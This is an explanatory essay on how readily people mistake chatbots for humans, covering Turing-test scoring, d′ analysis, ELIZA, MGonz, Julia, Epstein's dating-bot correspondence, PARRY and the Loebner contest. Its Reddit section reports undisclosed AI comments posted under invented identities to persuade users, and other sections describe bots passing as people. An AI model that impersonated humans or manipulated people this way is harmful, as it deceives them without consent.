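# How easily people are fooled by chatbots, and what this means for tests that rely on human judges

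## What does it mean to be fooled by a chatbot, and how is it measured?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation, usually in text. People have mistaken chatbots for humans since the 1960s, when ELIZA produced its replies by matching keywords and filling in templates. Researchers mostly study this mistake with the Turing test, in which a human judge holds a text conversation and then must say which party is a person and which is a machine. The hidden parties, human or machine, are called witnesses. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges picked one language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) as the human more often than they picked the real person.

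People can accept a result like that and still disagree about whether a machine has passed. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes some people who think that language models have passed and therefore show signs of thinking, others who accept that the models have passed but not that they are intelligent, and others who deny that they have passed. Much of this disagreement is philosophical, but some of it comes from using the words "pass" and "fooled" loosely.

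### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a question about a game. A man, a woman and a judge play. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, questions them by teleprinter, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge decide wrongly, so if asked about his hair he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, but insisting that she is the real woman does little good, since the man can type the same thing. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as when the man played.

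Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) could be programmed to play the imitation game well. They would play so well that a typical judge, after five minutes, "will not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification". Many people have since treated this prediction as a rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. In 2014, people claimed that a chatbot had passed because it had fooled 33% of its judges.

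The paper contains no such rule. Turing presented the sentence as a forecast, his own belief about the state of engineering around 2000. The standard he proposed is a comparison with another game and includes no percentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings of the test, and only the forecast gives them specific values. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing never said how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play.

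Two years later, Turing gave a very different date. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, cites that remark against the popular belief that he expected a machine to pass around the turn of the century. He may have become more pessimistic between 1950 and 1952. The simpler explanation is that his 70% forecast described an intermediate stage, since a judge who is right 70% of the time can still tell the machine from the person fairly well.

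### One witness or two

In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and must decide which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chooses the machine, and random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%. A machine passes in the usual sense if its win rate is not reliably below 50%. A win rate reliably above 50% is a stranger result, because it means judges identify the machine as the human more often than they identify the real person.

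In a two-party test the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. This form also goes back to Turing, who remarked in 1950 that examiners already play the game "with the player B omitted" when they question a student in person to find out whether the student understands something or has merely memorised it. The 1952 broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, replaced the lone judge with a jury whose members sometimes face a real man, and the machine passes if a "considerable proportion" of them fall for the pretence. Experimenters like the two-party form because they don't need two witnesses, one of them a person, online for every game.

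There is no agreed standard for passing the Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) applied several possible standards to their own result, in which judges called the best version of GPT-4 human in 49.7% of 855 games. It easily passed the 30% rule. It arguably passed a 50% rule too, but a witness that typed nothing could reach 50% if judges guessed at random. It failed when compared with real people, whom judges called human in 66% of games. A year later, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) did claim a pass, with 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for humans. The figures had hardly changed, so whether GPT-4 passed depended on which standard the reader applied.

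Comparing a program's score with a person's is difficult because the program has to pretend to be human, while the person only has to be honest. In one reading of Turing's game, a man and a machine both pretend to be women, so both have to deceive the judge. But the judge then doesn't know to look for a machine, and Jones and Bergen suspected in 2023 that this would lead judges to ask easier questions. They also expected the human score to fall as programs improve, because judges would then mistake more real people for machines (an error known as the confederate effect).

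Passing is also hard to establish statistically, because it often means that the experiment found no difference between the machine and some baseline. A critic can always reply that the experiment wasn't sensitive enough to detect one. Jones and Bergen addressed this by including weak programs such as ELIZA in the 2023 games. If judges couldn't identify even those as machines, the experiment would be too insensitive to be useful. They also considered a stricter criterion, which requires the machine to beat the baseline.

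### Four things people call being fooled

In either form of the test, the judge knows they may be talking to a machine and has to identify it. A wrong verdict means that the machine fooled someone who was trying to detect it.

A customer who chats for ten minutes with "Anna from support" and never wonders whether Anna exists is an unwarned user, someone with no reason to suspect a machine. The customer has assumed Anna is a person without weighing the evidence, which is perhaps sensible if everyone they wrote to before was a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the Turing test by distinguishing such users from the test's judges. It notes that ELIZA could seem intelligent to ordinary observers for quite long periods, but that Turing's test requires a program to survive repeated questioning by someone who knows that one of the two parties is a machine.

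People are sometimes described as fooled by a chatbot when they know it is a program but respond to it socially, for example by thanking it, apologising to it or feeling snubbed by its answer. They may still believe that it understands more than it does (the ELIZA effect). Asking them whether they are talking to a human or a machine won't reveal that belief, because they would answer correctly.

People also give information to chatbots, such as a diagnosis or a salary. Several quite different beliefs could lie behind this act. The user may believe that the chatbot is a nurse, or that it is a machine and so won't judge them. Or the user may have no particular belief and simply be answering the question on the screen.

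Each of these needs its own kind of experiment. Verdicts measure how often warned judges err. To learn what an unwarned user assumed, a researcher has to ask without first suggesting that the other party might be a machine. Researchers can measure social responses by observing how people treat a machine after learning what it is, and disclosure by recording what people reveal to it, ideally alongside what they would reveal to a person. A figure of 54% among warned judges therefore doesn't establish how many unwarned customers take a program for a person. A reasonable guess is that more of them do, but this would have to be measured.

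### Discrimination and bias

Critics of the Turing test have long objected that people see minds in things so readily that a shallow program can pass. A pass would then reflect the judges' gullibility rather than the machine's intelligence.

Part of this objection can be tested by measurement. A judge may call a machine human because they can't tell it from a person, or because they call nearly everybody human. Psychologists distinguish between bias, which is a judge's general tendency to answer "human" or "machine", and discrimination, which is how well the judge tells the two apart regardless of that tendency.

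Judges can be biased towards answering either "human" or "machine". In 1952, Turing worried that suspicious jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of a mistake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science connects this risk with the single-witness form of the test in particular. Judges in the 2023 games did lean towards "AI", which Jones and Bergen tentatively attributed to a strong dislike of being deceived or to a belief that few humans were online. There was some evidence for the second explanation. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 of 6,845 games because the judge had met only machines in the previous three, and feedback from players suggested that such judges had come to expect another one.

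The standard measure of discrimination is d′ (say "d-prime"). Let H be the share of humans whom a judge calls human, and F the share of machines that the same judge calls human. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A proportion p of the area under the curve lies to the left of z(p), so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function Φ converts a position back into a proportion. If a judge calls humans and machines human equally often, then H = F and d′ is zero, whatever that shared rate is.

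Take two invented judges, one trusting and one suspicious, who question the same mixture of people and machines.

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Humans called human (H) | 90% | 50% |
| Machines called human (F) | 70% | 22% |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.00 |
| z(F) | 0.52 | −0.77 |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Correct verdicts, if half the witnesses are human | 60% | 64% |
| Expected accuracy when choosing between two witnesses | 70% | 71% |

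The machine fools the trusting judge more than three times as often as the suspicious one, yet the two judges are equally good at telling people from machines, to within rounding. The same machine would score well above 50% in an experiment with only trusting judges and below 30% in one with only suspicious judges. Comparing the machine's score with the human score helps, because the machine scores lower than people do with both judges. But the gap is 20 points for one judge and 28 for the other, so subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't remove the bias.

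Why does subtracting the z-values do better? Suppose that each witness leaves the judge with an impression of humanness, which we can write as a number. Impressions of machines scatter in a bell curve around 0, and impressions of humans in an equally wide curve around d′. The judge answers "human" whenever the impression exceeds some personal threshold c. This gives H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c), and therefore

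$$z(H) - z(F) = (d' - c) - (-c) = d'$$

The threshold cancels out. In the example, the only real difference between the two judges is their threshold, which is about −0.52 for the trusting judge and about 0.77 for the suspicious one.

Jones and Bergen calculated d′ for each judge in their 2023 data, counting a hit when a judge called a machine a machine. Counting a hit when a judge called a human a human would give the same d′, because z(1 − p) = −z(p). They had to adjust the counts slightly, since z is infinite at 0% and 100%. When a judge played only a few games, this adjustment can strongly affect the score. Someone who played once, met a machine and identified it would score 0.67 by their formula. Since 47% of participants played only once, many of the individual scores mean little.

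A forced choice between two witnesses deals with bias by design. The trusting judge can't answer "both are human", and the suspicious judge can't reject both. Each has to pick whichever witness leaves the stronger impression of humanness, and a general readiness to believe raises both witnesses alike, so c never enters the calculation. The human's impression minus the machine's has a mean of d′ and, because two independent scatters add up, a standard deviation of √2. The judge is right whenever that difference is above zero, which happens with probability

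$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For both invented judges this comes to roughly 70%, so the machine wins about 30% of the time. The match with Turing's forecast is a coincidence. The formula assumes bell curves of equal width and independent impressions, and real conversations may well break both assumptions. A judge with two witnesses can ask each the same question and compare the answers, which should help, but also has to split five minutes between them. Judges may still habitually pick, say, the left-hand window, but random placement stops this from favouring the machine.

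At d′ = 0 the formula gives 50%, the expected accuracy of a judge who sees no difference between machines and people. To do reliably worse, a judge has to pick up on a real difference and misread it. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, won 73% of its games. The judges' accuracy against it was therefore 27%, which corresponds to a d′ of about −0.87. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time. Slang and abbreviations could mislead judges in this way. Jones and Bergen noted that judges in the 2023 games often gave them as a reason for calling a machine human, but rarely as a reason for calling a real person human.

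An average of exactly 50% is harder to interpret. The judges may see no difference between the human and the chatbot, or some may read the cues correctly while others take the same cues to mean the opposite. The only way to distinguish these cases is to look at each judge's verdicts over many games.

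## Do people take chatbots for people outside a test?

Outside a test, nobody has to say whether they are talking to a person or a program, so most evidence about ordinary users comes from stories, chat logs and surveys. The oldest stories are about ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. Most of its users knew it was a program, although people often cite it as proof that humans are easy to fool.

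### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the procedure in detail because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it. Suppose a user types "I think my brother ignores me", and the script has a few simple rules for the word "my" (the sentence and most of the rules are invented).

1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary. As it goes, it reverses the pronouns, which gives "you think your brother ignores you".
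2. Both "I" and "my" are keywords. The script ranks "my" higher, so the program uses the rules for "my".
3. The first rule is a template, (0 YOUR 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. The template cuts the sentence into "you think", "your" and "brother ignores you".
4. A second rule, (WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR 3), puts the third piece into a stock phrase. The program prints "Why do you say your brother ignores you".

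The program needs no information about brothers to do this, so "My blicket ignores me" would get an equally good answer. Each time the same template matches, the program uses the next stock phrase on its list, starting over only after it has used them all, which makes the repetition harder to spot. The method also produces characteristic mistakes. In Weizenbaum's own example, the program replaces "you" with "I" before doing anything else, so "My brother likes you" would come back as "Why do you say your brother likes I".

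If a sentence contains no keyword, the program can print a stock remark such as "Please go on" or return to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, the program stores a transformed copy of that sentence. Several turns later it may print "Earlier you said your brother ignores you", which a user could easily take as a sign that someone has been thinking about what they said.

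The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk by restating what they say. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

Weizenbaum also described how such an impression survives bad replies. A speaker makes generous assumptions about the other party and explains away odd answers, sometimes thinking more highly of the other party as a result. Eventually the excuses may become so numerous and contradictory that the speaker gives up the impression. He offered this as an informal observation, without data, but it describes the later cases of mistaken identity well.

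### What ELIZA's users believed

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording people's conversations with the program, they accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. His friend, the computer scientist Alan Kay, recalled Weizenbaum's shock when speaking at a London meeting in October 2025, which Communications of the ACM reported. Kay said Weizenbaum had not realised that very brief exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

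The secretary knew she was typing to a program, so "delusional" seems too strong a word for her. Her wish for privacy doesn't show that she thought the program understood her, since people who keep diaries want privacy too. Other users give better evidence of the ELIZA effect. According to the same report, some believed the program was intelligently psychoanalysing them and asked for time alone with it, as they might with a therapist.

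Weizenbaum wrote in his 1966 paper that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many, what he had told them beforehand or how he had tried to convince them. He evidently saw the problem, because he immediately asked what experimental design would make the exercise more rigorous.

ELIZA is good evidence that people will confide in a program and credit it with understanding, but not that they mistake it for a person. Users can confide in a program while knowing that it is one, yet speakers at the London meeting tended to conflate the two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, said that language models can fool people into thinking they are people, and that users tell these machines their most private details because they have "a kind of relationship" with them.

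### Strangers who met a program without warning

Records of people who really didn't know they were talking to a program start later. In 1987 Mark Humphrys, then a student at University College Dublin, wrote his own version of ELIZA and replaced the therapist's sympathy with insults, sexual questions and abrupt changes of mood. The program had no memory and answered each message as if it were the first. Fellow students enjoyed it, but they knew it was a program. In February 1989 Humphrys connected it, now called MGonz, to a network that linked universities, so that it would answer anyone who messaged him while he was logged out.

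*How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008) describes an hour-and-a-half conversation between the program and a stranger at Drake University in Iowa on 2 May 1989. The program insulted the man, asked when he had last had sex and disputed his answer. He argued, boasted and eventually revised his story. He also noticed the repetition and complained that he was hearing something like a robot, but he thought that two people might be sharing the account, or that Humphrys might have stored his favourite insults on special keys. When a new phrase appeared, he took it as a sign that Humphrys had at last typed something himself.

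The program was lucky. It first asked about sex because the word "there" matched its list of sex words. Just as the man was growing suspicious, it remarked that Paris is a beautiful city, because "new" matched a list of holiday words. Several lines in the code refer to the speaker as a computer, but by chance the program printed none of them in this conversation.

The man left after a final round of abuse. Humphrys never found out who he was or whether he later realised what had happened. The record is still much better than usual, because Humphrys has published the full conversation and the source code. Readers can check whether the code could have produced the replies, which is useful because Humphrys had also built a command that let him insert his own messages among the program's.

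Humphrys credits the success largely to surprise. Conversations with friends who expected a program were short and silly, and he thought that nobody would talk for an hour and a half to something they knew was a machine. People now do this routinely with ChatGPT, so length alone is no longer a sign that someone is fooled. He also suggests that anger and sexual pride stopped the man from thinking clearly, which is plausible but rests mainly on one conversation. Another of his examples is Jenny18, a program that posed as an eighteen-year-old looking for sexual chat in 2001 and 2002. Its author, Jake Kaufman, gave it short, casual replies, including 500 ways of expressing confusion. Men appear to become aroused in the logs. Humphrys admits that some may have been pretending, and a man who suspected a program might also have carried on anyway.

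Julia was a program that Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for TinyMUD, a text-only virtual world in which players type to move between rooms and talk to each other. In *What's An Agent, Anyway?*, Foner (1993) describes how Julia gave directions, carried messages and repeated gossip. Julia connected to the game in the same way as a human player and had a female name, which attracted attention from men.

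In July 1992 a player whom Mauldin called Barry pursued Julia for 13 days. He repeatedly asked how it could answer so fast, and the program gave irrelevant excuses, such as a broken map. Once he asked directly whether it was synthetic, and another time it asked him whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer. He said he guessed it was real, but by the end of that day's log he had given up and suggested that it was fake. The next day he was still asking other players whether Julia was real, and one told him that it was "all macros", meaning stored commands. Even then he seems to have thought that a person was using them.

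Foner reprints Mauldin's log, which contains only about half of the exchanges because Mauldin removed the more indecent ones. Foner couldn't decide "whether Julia passed a Turing test here or Barry failed one". Nobody knows whether Barry ever realized that Julia was a program. Mauldin later told Quittner, a journalist writing for Time, that Barry had taken Julia's refusals for coyness. This is Mauldin's interpretation, though the log makes it easy to believe.

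Foner also interviewed a player called Lara, who had met Julia about a week earlier and didn't know it was a chatbot. She took Julia for a rather dull hockey fan, and wondered how such a fan could never have heard of the Stanley Cup. She tried to be patient with what she thought were poor social skills, and considered whether Julia had a disability such as Down's syndrome. After the interview she talked to Julia again, and within five or ten minutes she realized from the repeated questions that it was a program. A friend of hers was writing a similar one, so she knew such programs existed. But Foner had just asked for her impressions and remarked that Julia was peculiar, which may have been enough to make her suspicious.

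Players who knew that Julia was a program told others. After Foner introduced a newcomer called Robyn to Julia, about half of the players Robyn met over the next two or three hours warned her that Julia was artificial. Experienced players could sometimes spot a program by checking the list of who was online for someone who had been connected for days and was never idle. But a person could also fit this pattern. One of Foner's friends did, because he used software that reconnected him automatically whenever the server restarted.

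Barry was perhaps a lonely student with little idea of what computers could do, but Robert Epstein was fooled even though he knew the subject well. He was a psychologist who had directed an annual contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people, and he was editing a book about the Turing test. In *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007), he admits that he corresponded for nearly four months with a program he had found through an online dating service.

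"Ivana" sent him warm letters in clumsy English. She first claimed to live in California, then admitted that she lived in Russia. She wrote at length about her mother and her friends and ignored anything specific that he wrote. After two months he was concerned. In January she described a walk in the park, and he looked up the weather in her city. It was 12 degrees Fahrenheit (about −11 °C) and snowing heavily. When he asked about this, she ignored the question. Finally he sent a line of random letters, signed with love, and she replied with another long letter about her mother.

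Epstein blamed his own wish to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him. He also thought the poor English had helped, because it lowered his expectations and gave him a reason to forgive answers that didn't fit.

This is the weakest record of the three. Epstein published excerpts and his own memories but not the complete correspondence, and he never identified the operator. His test showed that nobody had paid attention to his last message, but a human swindler sending the same letters to hundreds of people could also have failed it. Retellings have also altered the story. Radiolab's *Clever Bots* calls the woman Svetlana and has the correspondence last two months, whereas in Epstein's version he began to have doubts after two months.

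In all these cases the user noticed that something was wrong but found an excuse for it. The man at Drake attributed it to special keys, Lara to a disability and Epstein to a foreigner's English. Weizenbaum had described this habit in 1966, but he expected the excuses to fail eventually, and they only sometimes did. Lara and Epstein learned the truth from direct evidence, but Barry and the man at Drake may never have learned it. A program is probably much more likely to pass as human if its usual faults resemble those of some familiar kind of person.

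### The undisclosed comments on Reddit

A much larger deception, this time with language models, took place between November 2024 and March 2025. To find out whether a language model could change people's minds, researchers at the University of Zurich posted machine-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments.

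404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the comments were posted under invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to BGR, the researchers also tailored arguments to particular users based on their earlier Reddit posts.

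Users of the forum award a mark called a delta to a commenter who changes their view. In their draft paper, the researchers claimed that their comments earned deltas between three and six times as often as those of human users. They also wrote that, throughout the experiment, no user had raised the concern that a machine might have written the comments.

Only this last claim bears on whether people were fooled, and the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect from an experiment of this size. Readers who suspect a machine can scroll past, vote the comment down or complain privately without making a public accusation. The researchers' review could have removed the most obvious giveaways. Unlike MGonz and Julia, the program did not have to keep up a long conversation, because a single well-made comment could earn a delta. A reader who awards one has found the argument convincing, but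 may not have thought about who wrote it.

Still, it seems unlikely that many readers recognized the accounts as chatbots and said nothing. People on the forum enjoy arguing, so someone would surely have exposed an account that falsely claimed to be an assault survivor. The experiment makes it likely that most readers assumed a human author, but it can't show what proportion did.

After hearing from the researchers, the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members about the study in late April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that the accounts had broken the forum's rules against undisclosed AI, and that the researchers had used invented identities to manipulate people. They filed a complaint with the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and announced formal legal demands against the researchers.

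The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking them, in a message to the moderators quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator.

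The dispute involves a real difficulty. Asking people for permission to show them hidden machine-written comments warns them, and the study is about people who haven't been warned. Researchers often deal with this by recruiting volunteers with a vague description of the study and explaining everything afterwards. The Zurich team could perhaps have done the same on a private copy of the forum, though this would have been less realistic. The team also didn't need to invent a history of sexual assault to answer its research question.

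### People who know it is a machine

Most people who talk to ChatGPT know that it is a machine. They may still treat it like a person, and two communication researchers at Stanford, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, argued in their 1996 book *The Media Equation* that people do this with computers in general. In one of their experiments, people completed a session with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on a different one, or with pencil and paper. Those who used the same computer gave it kinder ratings, much as people avoid criticising a teacher to his face. Participants later denied having done this.

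On Reeves and Nass's account, people can spare a computer's feelings without believing it has any, because they apply a social habit before thinking about whether it makes sense. Evelien Heyselaar published a direct replication of the politeness experiment in 2023, but found no such politeness towards the computer. She suggested that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. If so, people's politeness towards chatbots may also fade, although a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences gives far more social cues than a desktop computer did in the 1990s.

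People can thank a chatbot without believing it has an inner life. In a survey published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1, "clearly not an experiencer", to 100. One third chose 1, and the other 67% allowed at least some possibility of experience. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings. The survey dates from the early period of public use of ChatGPT, when chatbots were much weaker than those of 2026.

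The 67% includes people who chose 5 out of 100 and people who are nearly certain that the answer is no but dislike the word "clearly", so it doesn't show that two thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious.

In a 2025 paper, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues used survey answers from 2023 and found that about one in five American adults thought some existing AI system was sentient. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, whose paper also came out in 2025, asked members of the American public in 2024 to estimate the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by the end of 2024. The median answer was 5%, while AI researchers gave a median of 1%.

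The same person could consistently give all three answers. Someone who thinks there is about a 5% chance that an AI system feels anything might choose 5 on Colombatto and Fleming's scale and join the majority, but would say no to a yes-or-no question and give 5% when asked for a probability. The surveys used different samples and wording, so their results should not be subtracted from one another. Colombatto and Fleming also asked about one product, while the 2025 papers asked about AI systems in general. The broader question should have been easier to agree with, because a single sentient system anywhere would be enough, yet only a fifth said yes.

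Politeness is a less convincing explanation for these answers. In Reeves and Nass's experiment, people were kind to the computer that asked the questions. ChatGPT didn't ask the questions in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, so respondents had nobody to flatter. A company whose chatbot asks its own users whether it has feelings should expect their answers to be too generous.

It is unclear whether these answers express a belief. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who attributed more experience to ChatGPT also attributed to it more of the mental states that normally go with experience, which suggests that respondents had something definite in mind. But people who move one slider to the right tend to move the next one too, whatever the question. The link with use is also ambiguous. Long conversations may persuade people that ChatGPT has experiences, or people who already think so may enjoy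 the conversations more.

A minority of people may believe that some AI system has experiences, and many others may not have ruled it out. Being unsure about this is different from mistaking a chatbot for a person.

### Why the cases give no rate

The cases of the Drake student, Barry and Epstein show that unwarned people can mistake a chatbot for a person, that the mistake can last for hours or even months, and that expertise doesn't always prevent it. Nobody counted the people who weren't fooled, so the cases don't show how common the mistake is or whether unwarned people are easy to fool.

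A single published conversation doesn't show how often a program fools people. A program that fooled five of 1,000 strangers for an hour could supply as impressive a conversation as one that fooled 500. Humphrys mentions friends and strangers who reached MGonz without warning and broke off at once, but he doesn't say how many. It is also hard to tell whether these people were fooled. One friend answered the program's greeting as though Humphrys had typed it and asked where he was. The friend may have left because he recognised a machine, or because he thought Humphrys was being rude.

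Anecdotes leave out both the people who saw through a program immediately and those who never did, and there is no way to know which group is larger. Epstein could write his article only because he found out he was writing to a program. Someone who exchanged letters with a similar program, lost interest and moved on without finding out would have no story to tell.

The share of users who count as fooled also depends on when researchers ask them. Lara would count as fooled if asked during her first week with Julia, but not if asked later. A useful study would ask each user, at a fixed point in the conversation, to describe the other party. It would have to include everyone who started a conversation, even those who left after one line.

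The Zurich researchers came closest to measuring how often people take chatbots for people outside a test. They knew how many comments they had posted, and they could have asked a sample of the people who replied to describe the commenter. Instead, they counted how often the comments changed people's minds, and by the time the experiment became public, the moderators had already told the whole forum who wrote the comments.

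## What did the early staged tests show about judges?

Unlike the stories about unwarned users, staged tests include a verdict from everyone who took part. Several results became famous: half of a panel fooled in 1991, 59.3% at an Indian festival in 2011, and 33% at the Royal Society in 2014. All of these programs chose their replies from stored phrases or assembled them from the judge's own words. If they passed for people, much of the reason must lie with the judges or the rules.

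### PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient, at Stanford in the early 1970s. The program compared each sentence from the interviewer with stored patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. A malevolent sentence, such as "You belong in a hospital", raised the program's values for fear, anger or mistrust, and any other sentence lowered them. PARRY then picked a ready-made reply to suit the current values, such as a hostile one if anger was high. If it recognised nothing, it could ask what the interviewer meant or change the subject.

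*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) tested whether experts could tell the program from real patients. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one paranoid patient and the program by teletype. To avoid irrelevant questions, the researchers didn't tell them that one of the two was a program. They then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, explained that one interview in each pair was with a program, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). Psychiatrists might know too little about computers, so Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right (48%).

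Both groups did about as well as if they had guessed at random. But with only 41 replies, the true success rate among psychiatrists could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 67%. Everyone also read the same few interviews, so the success rate on other interviews is even more uncertain.

A judge in a Turing test asks questions in order to spot a machine, and nobody in this study did both. The interviewers could ask whatever they liked but had no reason to look for a machine, while the readers were looking for one but couldn't ask anything. In one interview the psychiatrist asks how the patient likes the hospital, and the program replies, "I don't communicate very much with others." A suspicious interviewer might have repeated the question, but this one asked whether other people at the hospital got on the patient's nerves. Colby and Hilf admitted that their program would fail if experts in both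 psychiatry and computing did the interviewing, so the design of the study probably accounts for much of the result.

### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a theatre equipment manufacturer, funded an annual prize for the most humanlike program. Robert Epstein, whom a dating program later fooled, organised the first contest at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber, who served as a referee, described the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

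The committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it added two restrictions. Each program and each hidden human had a single announced topic, and judges had to keep to it. Judges also had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile", which the referees took to mean talking as they would to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. A judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket.

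The committee recruited the ten judges from the public through a newspaper advertisement and chose them for their lack of computing expertise. The judges faced six programs and two people. The committee had planned for four people, but some of the rented equipment failed. To meet press deadlines, the committee also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight terminals from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began. The average rank decided the prize.

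On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. But five of the ten judges classed the best program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human, and one newspaper reported that a computer had fooled half the panel. Judges classed the other five programs as human three times in total, twice for a program about relationship problems by PARRY's author and once for a simulated seven-year-old.

Weintraub's announced topic, "whimsical conversation", was a style rather than a subject, so his program's replies fit it even when they ignored a question or returned a mangled copy of the judge's sentence. After the contest Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, but Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub's second idea, repeating a question several times, broke the same rule. Daniel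 Dennett, the philosopher who headed the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to overestimate programs.

The scoring may have forced some errors too. The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals were people, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who classed one of these people as a machine therefore had to class a program as human. Epstein replied that the instructions could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that two judges had ignored them anyway by calling just one terminal human. Shieber thought that two cases proved his point, since there were only eight such errors in all.

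Shieber's larger complaint was that the contest served no scientific purpose. He argued that a prize for an invention works when the goal is clear and just beyond existing technology. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959 and won in 1977, met both conditions. Shieber imagined a flight prize founded in 1492 and awarded every year regardless of progress. Someone wins with springs on his shoes, and his rivals spend the next 25 years building bigger springs. Epstein had concluded from the contest that there had been little progress since ELIZA, but the contest could hardly have detected work of a different kind. Shieber wanted a committee to reward promising research instead.

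### When judges take people for machines

One of the two hidden people in 1991 was Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare. Shieber counted three judges who took her for a machine, while Epstein counted two. At least one judge decided that "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

This is called the confederate effect because the contest's organisers called the hidden humans confederates. It arises because judges compare each witness with their idea of what people are like, and real people can fail to fit that idea. The judge made the inference about Clay, but the rules encouraged it by keeping her to one subject, which gave her little chance to show ignorance of anything else.

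The judges were fairly good at telling people from programs, although the press described half of them as fooled. Shieber counted 3 of 20 verdicts (15%) in which judges mistook a person for a program, and 8 of 60 (13%) in which they mistook a program for a person. Pooling all these verdicts gives a d′ slightly over 2, far above the 0.76 of the two invented judges earlier. For Weintraub's program alone, d′ falls to about 1.

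The 2003 contest, at the University of Surrey, did not restrict topics. Nine judges each spent five minutes with eight programs and two people, then scored each one on a scale where 1 meant "definitely a machine" and 4 "probably a human". Shah and Henry, in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, report mean scores of 3.87 for the hidden woman and 3.67 for the hidden man, both below "probably a human". One judge gave the man a 1 and a program called Jabberwock a 4. General suspicion would have lowered both scores, so this judge must have found the program more humanlike than the man.

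Shah and Henry showed transcripts from the contest to 99 children and adults, one transcript each. Of the 24 who read Jabberwock's conversation with this judge, 21 recognised the program. Another 25 read the same judge's conversation with the hidden man. Four of them called the man a machine, one because "he knows a lot", but 19 called the judge a machine.

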